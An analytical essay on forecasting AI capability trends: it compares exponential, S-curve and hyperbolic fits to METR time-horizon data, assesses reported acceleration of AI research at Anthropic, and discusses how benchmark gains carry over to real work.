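| Two parts, both exponentials | Error on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, largely because it is the only curve fitted by minimising that error. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when *γ*₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve, yet its error is eight times as large. The two-part S-curve could likewise have come close to the single one, but its error is seven times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these differences in how the curves were fitted make the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's line.

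Scoring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes, adds 300 to the total squared error. Predicting zero for GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. The S-curve reconstructed above gives GPT-4 a horizon of just 10 to 20 seconds. It gives GPT-2 well under a thousandth of a second, while METR's estimate is about a second.

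Measuring errors in minutes is reasonable for someone who cares about hours of work saved and not about what GPT-2 could do. But METR's uncertainty is proportional to the horizon, so squaring the errors in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Comparisons between models are more precise than that interval suggests, but a typical error of 5 minutes instead of 18 is still weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

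### The fitted ceiling against later models

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On the same tasks, METR measured Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, well over an hour above the fitted ceiling. METR added that result to its published estimates on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's sample stops at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

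This is an out-of-sample failure, but not decisive by itself. The interval for Opus 4.5 started at 1 hour 50 minutes, so its true horizon could have been below the ceiling. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* also noted that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Someone who looked only at the 80% figures that winter could reasonably have seen a plateau.

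But adding Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sample, removes the evidence for that particular ceiling. For the six leading models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, an exponential has a total squared error of about 6,550, even when errors are measured in minutes. An S-curve with a ceiling of ten hours and an inflection in February 2026 has a total of about 6,730, less than 3% higher. The original S-curve has about twice as much error as either. The best-fitting ceiling therefore rises from three and a half hours to any value from about ten hours up.

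Later models went much further. The table compares them with the reconstructed S-curve and with two exponentials that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | S-curve | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.9 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
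| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 hours | 3.4 | 6.0 | 22 |

The 40-hour figure is a second-hand report of METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claims that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The last two rows also use newer task sets than the S-curve was fitted to. When METR switched task sets in January 2026, Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.55, to allow for an increase as large as GPT-5's, still leaves almost eight hours, more than twice the S-curve's ceiling.

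METR's long-run exponential also did badly, missing by more than the S-curve for Opus 4.5 and by about as much for Opus 4.6. The four-month exponential came closest in every row, but it relies on a window chosen with hindsight, and it was still too low by a factor of nearly two for the later models. The results are therefore strong evidence against a plateau at three and a half hours, but they don't show that METR's original trend line was right.

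The two-part model allowed more growth, but its ceiling was probably still too low. Ge and colleagues write that its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The 207-day line reaches about five hours by then. At that point the reasoning part would be near its inflection point, with about half its effect still to come, and the base part would be levelling off, so the total could do little more than double. That implies a ceiling of around ten hours, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February.

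Scott Alexander judged the paper more harshly in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, ranking it first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" based on a chart that compares its curve with the next model released. One model was weak evidence for that verdict in the spring of 2026, but the models released since have supported it.

Ge and colleagues can partly defend their paper by its stated aim, which was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They called continued exponential growth plausible and offered the S-curve as an alternative deserving equal consideration. Their curve's quick failure is consistent with the broader point that a few data points can't settle the long-run shape. But the version accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the inflection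 point has already passed and doesn't address the models that overtook the curve. It also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating forecasts, and comparing the curve with those models would have been a natural first step.

### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about the limits of the data without committing to a particular ceiling. It reanalyses the results from METR's January 2026 tasks with a method from educational testing that, like the ECI's, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

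Ability then follows one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, while a quadratic means the growth rate keeps rising. A power law can bend upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off. The analysis scores each curve by how well it predicts results left out of the fit. The four scores differ by at most about six points, which the post treats as a tie, but the curves give very different forecasts.

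| Curve for ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
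| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

(The ranges contain 95% of the probability under each curve. The dates fit a calendar month of about 730 hours better than the working month of 167 hours used elsewhere.)

Each range assumes its curve is the right one. A forecaster who believes in the straight line would be 95% sure the 125-year mark won't come before June 2031, while one who believes in the quadratic would expect it in 2029. Choosing between the curves requires a reason other than the scores. The ranges are also too narrow, as the post says, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact.

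A commenter from METR objected that the analysis left out the oldest models. He guessed that a straight line or a power law bending slightly upwards would fit best over the whole period since 2019. A refit with all the data brought the scores even closer together, within about three points, though every smooth curve fitted poorly around a kink in the record. The power-law fit somewhat favoured accelerating growth and gave no support to growth slower than exponential. But the saturating curve fitted about as well, so that result depends partly on which curves a forecaster allows.

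The post also claims that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. METR put the latest model's 80% horizon at 42 minutes. The post puts it at only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random from those of a given length, and around 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. The first estimate is much lower because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought his results differed from the post's because the post mixes tasks that people completed with tasks whose lengths METR only estimated, and counts the noise in those estimates as variation in difficulty.

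Even a twentyfold disagreement about the level of the time horizon affects the forecasts no more than the choice of curve does. With the straight line, using random tasks instead of average ones delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months. Replacing the straight line with the quadratic brings the forecast date for a 125-year horizon forward by 31 months.

### Curves that reach infinity

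The best-known forecast to use a faster-than-exponential curve is AI 2027, a scenario that a team of forecasters published in April 2025. In one version of its timeline model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the initial doubling time is *T* and each doubling takes *d* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*T* + *Td* + *Td*² + … + *Td*ⁿ⁻¹ = *T*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*)

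With *T* = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, this sum never exceeds 45 months, no matter how many doublings it includes, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The curve starts from the model's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and runs as follows.

| Months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
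| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves differ by about 20% after one year and by a factor of 155 after three. The exponential and the S-curve with a 32-hour ceiling also differed by about 20% at month 12.

In a long critique published that summer, a computational physicist pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on *T* and *d*, so a model that started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity in the same 45 months. The AI 2027 team had given this curve about 40% of the weight without allowing any uncertainty in the 10% figure, and he found the team's reasons for choosing it over others weak. He also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one went to infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

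The team replied that the starting horizon and the doubling time are linked. If each doubling gets easier as AI gets more capable, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much earlier on the same curve, where doublings take much longer. This answers the nanosecond example but doesn't show that doublings get easier, and the team agreed that many different curves fit the past data.

Their main argument is theoretical. If an AI system is better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate never falls below the threshold, so its horizon is infinite. If such a system will ever exist, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then, because an exponential is finite at every date. They add that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one task to another. Going from a horizon of 1,000 years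 to 2,000 should then take less progress than going from one minute to two.

The argument is sound if such systems are coming, but it doesn't establish when growth would become faster than exponential. That could happen only after horizons reach a month, or a century. One of the team judged from his own coding experience that the effect would become substantial at horizons between weeks and months, and conceded that the model's curve was too aggressive at shorter ones. On that view, METR's record up to 2025 shouldn't have shown much acceleration of this kind, and the team agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for it.

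METR's scoring complicates the argument because it holds AI systems to a fixed success rate, regardless of how often people succeed. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI system that exactly matched them would have a finite horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares AI systems with people at each task length, and argues that horizons measured this way probably grow hyperbolically, which means they approach infinity at a finite date. It accepts that METR's own horizons probably grow exponentially, but claims that the fixed success rate understates how fast AI is approaching human performance on long tasks. The horizon in the title is about 845,000 years, but the post's argument doesn't depend on the human data being good enough for an accurate prediction.

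For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than either a hyperbola or a straight line in hours. That is evidence against one particular accelerating curve, from a period when the longest horizons were about an hour. The Bayesian reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at an unknown date. Fitting the curve hardly changed the probabilities initially assumed for that date, so the data contained almost no information about it, just as early results cannot determine the level at which an S-curve would flatten.

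The critic also found that the "exponential" version of AI 2027's model was not exponential in calendar time, because it assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2022 had gone more slowly than it would have with no help from AI. The team traced this to a coding error, and fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix and the other corrections and improvements, none of which came from new data on time horizons, moved the median under one forecaster's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029.

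### A chain of S-curves

Many people who expect each technology to follow an S-curve still expect exponential growth overall. They think the gains from each method of improving AI start slowly, speed up and level off, but another method takes over before overall growth stalls. Alexander's example of the airspeed record, which successive kinds of engine pushed upwards, fits this pattern. Ge and colleagues describe AI similarly, with larger models and more training data as one curve and reasoning as the next.

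They also prove a theorem about such chains. It multiplies *k* S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance *α* of at least 2 apart:

*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*x* − *α*) × *σ*(*x* − 2*α*) × … × *σ*(*x* − *kα*)

Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) and *x* is time. Before the first inflection, all *k* factors grow exponentially, so their product grows like *e*^(*kx*). Each factor stops contributing to growth once it passes its inflection, so the growth rate falls from *k* to *k* − 1, then *k* − 2, and so on to zero. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

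With four factors, the doubling time before the last inflection is four times as long as at the start. In METR's record the doubling time has instead shortened, and is 196 days for models since 2019 but 89 days for models since 2024. The two-part model can produce a speed-up because the "1 +" in its formula means that reasoning has no effect until it appears. The theorem drops that term, so it doesn't describe the history that Ge and colleagues set out to explain. The plateau at the end follows from fixing *k* in advance, since a fifth factor would have postponed it.

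Suppose instead that each method eventually multiplies the horizon by 16, and that methods reach their midpoints 16 months apart. If each method makes most of its gains in the eight months or so on either side of its midpoint, the gains overlap and the doubling time only varies between about 3.5 and 4.7 months. The combined trend would look like a straight line on METR's chart. The table starts at the midpoint of the latest method, with a horizon of ten hours.

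| Months later | New methods keep arriving | No new method arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | 21 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 30 |
| 12 | 75 | 37 |
| 16 | 160 | 40 |
| 24 | 640 | 42 |

The histories before month 0 are almost identical, because a method 16 months from its midpoint has added only about 5% to the horizon. Even at month 8, the two cases differ by only a quarter, well within METR's error for one model. By the time the chart clearly showed a plateau, the missing method would be about a year late. Researchers might know sooner, from training runs that had stopped bringing gains or from promising methods that hadn't worked.

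The size of each step matters as much as whether the next one arrives. If progress comes from two or three big methods, as in the table, one failure can stop growth for years. If it comes from hundreds of improvements worth a few per cent each, losing one would hardly matter, and the trend would end only if improvements in general became scarce. The total curve could look the same in both cases. Ge and colleagues note that both of their components could be split further, into data, training methods and network design, but that too little is public about leading models to do so.

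They conclude that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Anyone who extends METR's exponential assumes that improvements will keep arriving at roughly the past rate, whether or not anyone can name the next one. That assumption has held so far, but the record behind it contains few large changes of method, and people identified those only after they had worked.

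*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* forecasts that AI systems will handle month-long tasks by the end of 2027 at the recent pace, or the end of 2029 at the long-run pace. It advises against extending either line much past one working month. By the time systems reach that point, they may be automating much of AI research, which would steepen the curve, while limits on power, chips or data could slow the growth of computing around 2030.

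## Whether the pace has changed, and why

A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes that progress will continue at the same rate as in the years used to draw it. If the rate changed during those years, the line shows an average of the old and new rates, and the forecast will be wrong whether progress continues at the new rate or returns to the old one. AI progress seems to have sped up in 2024, when companies began training reasoning models. It may have sped up again at Anthropic in late 2025, though some of the evidence comes from models that the company hasn't released.

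### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes built for the study. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

They also prepared the data in four ways. Their usual method keeps only models that beat every earlier one. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turn the record into a daily series, one by holding it flat between releases and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight lines prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same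 with all four methods.

The researchers then fitted eight curves to each version of the data, with *y* as ability and *t* as time.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate *a* + *bt* for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each kind of model |
| Line with at most one bend | *a* + *bt*, with *b* changing once if the data justify it | Changes once, or never |
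| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Of the eight curves compared, only the two that allow a break could have shown a slowdown, and none levels off at a ceiling. The comparison therefore tested for acceleration and could provide little evidence about a plateau.

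The researchers tested each curve by fitting it to the earliest results and predicting the later ones, then adding one more result to the fit and repeating the process. Their main criterion was the typical error in predicting results up to six months ahead. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than non-reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well, so the researchers couldn't determine a growth rate.

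This was an out-of-sample test, but the idea of separating reasoning models from the rest came from hindsight. The ECI test begins in June 2024, three months before OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, so nobody could have drawn a separate trend line for reasoning models then. The split describes the past well but doesn't help predict the next change.

It also doesn't isolate a cause. Over the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. They also let models use more computing power on each answer. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it usually can in mathematics and programming, and those subjects dominate all three measures on which progress sped up.

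A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best, so Epoch AI found no change in pace there. It suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on working with as few attempts as the benchmark allows and without tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

On the public ECI, the separate lines quoted earlier rise by about 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Whether the frontier has sped up again since 2024 depends on the starting point. It rose by nearly 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, then by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 167 in September 2026. That looks like a slight slowdown. But if the first period starts from o1 in December 2024 instead, its rate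 is only about 11 points a year, and the later rate looks 40% faster.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

Public scores show a model's ability only after a company releases it, and they don't show how the company made it. Anthropic let METR look more closely for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

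METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

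The interval covers statistical error under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

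METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of the staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They don't seem to have set out to confirm a speed-up, since thezvi says the team hadn't expected a substantial one. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

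*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, lists possible errors in the estimate. The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, and because AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects.

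The slow baseline matters a great deal because the result is the ratio of later growth to baseline growth. If the AECI grew by 10 points a year in the baseline period and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. But if a normal rate for the baseline period would have been 13 points a year, the later growth is only about 1.5 times normal.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in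 the coming weeks".

METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. The estimate is therefore more credible than a company's unsupported claim about itself, but much less credible than an analysis outsiders could repeat.

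### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

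METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier pace. The speedup from AI is a different ratio, which compares the present pace with what it would be if Anthropic's researchers had no AI to help them. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives a speedup of 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 times at the high end. These figures assume that AI gave no help during the earlier period. If it gave some, its total effect is larger.

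Anthropic's August 2026 risk report compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the public version, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup just below 2 times, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

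The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The measurements are too uncertain to establish whether the figure is above or below 2.

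In informal Slack polls, employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity, estimating that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that 12 was the average answer and that the average had doubled within a few months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes an experiment in a tenth of the time may still have to wait just as long for it to run.

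The amount of code is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), at METR, calculates that this implies a researcher's total output has more than doubled through coding tools alone, though others at METR disagree. A simple version of such a calculation treats research output *Q* as a combination of code *C* and all other work *W*:

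*Q* = *C*^*s* × *W*^(1 − *s*)

Here *s* measures the importance of coding on a scale from 0 to 1. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^*s*. That factor is 1.5 if *s* is 0.2, 2 if *s* is one third, and 2.8 if *s* is one half.

The weak point is the assumption, which Kwa states openly, that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Code that is easy to produce tends to be longer and to include things nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If half of today's code adds nothing, the useful amount has risen fourfold rather than eightfold, and the middle estimate falls from 2 to 1.6. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

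### A step or a steeper slope

One large improvement could explain why the AECI rose unusually fast over the year, even if the underlying rate did not change. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and found a rise of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scored about 5.8 points above the line, or five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1 point above the line.

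This pattern suggests that Mythos was exceptional and that Anthropic's other models were improving as before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If its size explains the jump, later models might improve more slowly, though possibly still faster than the old pace. The post also suggests Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores relative to Epoch AI's.

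Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that AI is helping to develop new models. A model reflects research done well before its release, so Mythos had little opportunity to contribute to Opus 4.7, even if Mythos was very useful.

The next table compares a one-time jump with a faster rate of progress, both starting in October 2025. It uses Anthropic's 13.6 points as the old rate, though the trend line that produced that figure includes a few months of results from after that month.

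| Months after October 2025 | Gain at the old rate | Old rate plus one 5.8-point step in April 2026 | 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.8 points | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| 18 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 38.8 |
| 24 | 27.2 | 33.0 | 51.7 |

In April 2026 the step and the steeper slope gave almost the same score, so Mythos Preview's result could not show which was right. By October they differed by more than six points. The most useful evidence comes from models finished between those dates, and most of the ones METR had were unreleased. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

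The technical document Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated an acceleration of 1.7, and adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. According to thezvi, these internal results rule out a jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, though he accepts that someone who saw only public models could reasonably describe progress that way.

The internal results favour a steeper slope, but less decisively than thezvi suggests. If the rate never changed but one 5.8-point step came halfway through the year, a straight line through evenly spaced results from that year would still be about 1.6 times as steep as the old line. That ratio is inside METR's confidence interval and close to the 1.7 in the Haiku document. The case for a lasting change depends on a few models that outsiders can't test, and Anthropic's next few releases should provide a better test.

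### Catching up and spending more

Anthropic could also have improved faster because it started from behind. OpenAI's models had been the first to reach 135, 140, 145 and 150 on the ECI. To catch up, a company must improve faster than the frontier for a while.

Suppose the frontier rises by a steady 15 points a year. A company that improves by 11 points a year for 18 months falls 6 points behind. To catch up over the next year, it must gain 21 points, 1.9 times its earlier rate. Its acceleration would match METR's estimate even though the frontier hadn't sped up. METR's lower figure for all developers and its warning about Anthropic's slow early growth both fit this catching-up explanation.

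But catching up can explain only part of the recent progress. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 on the ECI in June 2026, when no released model had reached 163, so Anthropic had caught up with the frontier by then. If catching up was the main cause, Anthropic's rate of progress should then have fallen back to the frontier's. But the models it finished from July onwards raised METR's estimate of that rate.

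Another possible cause is that companies are increasing their research inputs faster. Ability often rises by about the same amount each time the inputs multiply by a given factor. If *I* stands for all the inputs to research, including computing power, staff and data, a simple form is

*y* = *a* + *k* ln *I*

In this model, steady progress requires inputs to grow exponentially, and progress speeds up if the yearly growth factor rises. Quadrupling the inputs every year produces progress twice as fast as doubling them.

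Revenue gives a rough idea of how quickly the money for those inputs has grown. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. If research inputs grew by the same factors, the formula implies that progress in 2026 would be about 1.8 times as fast as in 2024, since ln 8 is 1.8 times ln 3.2, even if AI did none of the research.

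The actual effect is probably smaller. AI companies spend investors' money as well as revenue, so their inputs don't follow revenue closely. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. That is evidence against the most obvious version of this explanation and against model size as the main cause. Growth in other inputs, such as staff, data or computing for experiments, may have contributed, but the public version of METR's report doesn't establish how much.

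Todd's figures also show how total revenue can accelerate even when each company's growth rate stays the same. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if one company starts with 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 20% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third.

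Similarly, an index of the frontier steepens when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one, even if both keep improving at their old rates.

### What a changing rate does to a forecast

Suppose the frontier is rising by 15 ECI points a year. How long it will take to rise another 15 or 45 points depends on which explanation is right.

| What happens to the rate | Months to gain 15 points | Months to gain 45 points |
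|---|---|---|
| Stays at 15 a year | 12 | 36 |
| One immediate 6-point step, then 15 a year | 7 | 31 |
| Rises to 30 a year and stays there | 6 | 18 |
| Rises to 30 for one year, then returns to 15 | 6 | 24 |
| Rises to 30 for one year, then falls to 7.5 | 6 | 36 |
| Starts at 15 and doubles every year | 9 | 19 |

A larger model could cause the step, and catching up or a burst of spending could cause a temporary doubling. The last row is closer to what would happen if AI kept making AI research faster. The forecasts differ by only six months for the smaller gain, but by a year and a half for the larger one.

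Three of the rows are identical for the first year, so results from that year can't show which one is right. In one of them, the rate of progress doubles for a year and then falls to half its original level, so the 45-point gain comes no sooner than if the rate had never changed. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect the faster rate to last.

*METR Time Horizons* gives reasons to doubt that the faster pace since 2024 will last. It argues that if the gains since then came mainly from scaling up reinforcement learning, companies could probably keep scaling it that quickly for little more than another year. Suppose a company uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning and increases the amount tenfold each year. After two years, reinforcement learning would need as much computing power as the company originally had in total, and from then on it could grow little faster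 than that total. The post adds that if the main cause was using more computing power for each answer, progress should also soon return to its pace before 2024. The public ECI had shown no such return by September 2026, when Astra's score was slightly above the trend line for reasoning models.

METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outside forecasters can't judge which limit is closest.

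A single line fitted across the change of pace would give a poor forecast whether the faster rate continued or the old one returned. If the AECI rose by 13.6 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and then by 25.8 points over the next year, the average over the whole period is about 18 points a year. A forecast based on that average would put a 45-point gain about 30 months away. The gain would take 21 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the old one.

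## Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

A forecaster can know exactly how fast models are improving on a benchmark and still misjudge how fast they are becoming useful. Suppose a job has two parts, writing code and judging whether the result is worth keeping, and succeeds only if both go well. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on the coding but stays at 40% on the judging, its success rate on the whole job rises from 20% to 36%. A benchmark that tests only coding would measure the first improvement correctly, but even a model with a perfect score on it would fail at the whole job 60% of the time.

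### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

METR's original paper listed five differences between its tasks and real work, which Witkin uses in his critique. A computer scores every task, so the tasks tend to have clear answers. The model doesn't work with or compete against anyone else. Few tasks limit the model's resources or heavily penalize a single mistake, and its surroundings mostly stay the same unless it changes them. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that workplace tasks are often connected to one another and that their goals are sometimes unclear.

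In its March 2025 paper, METR also rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main result. It is a good reason to doubt that a model with a one-hour horizon can do an hour of ordinary work. Forecasters also need to know whether success rises more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones. METR found no obvious sign that it does, but even its messiest tasks had to be ones a computer could score.

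Witkin is harsher about the human times. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 of its tasks, about three per task, by engineers recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin objects that slower people therefore earned more.

The bonuses partly offset this incentive. Everyone who succeeded at a task got half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest also got the full rate times that average. On a task averaging four hours, someone paid $75 an hour would earn $675 for being the fastest, at three hours, and $525 for finishing in five. But someone with no hope of being the fastest would still earn $75 for every extra hour.

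ErnestScribbler found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons much more than the horizons' growth. Witkin's objections are therefore stronger against claims about what models can do today than against the trend.

### What agents accomplish inside AI companies

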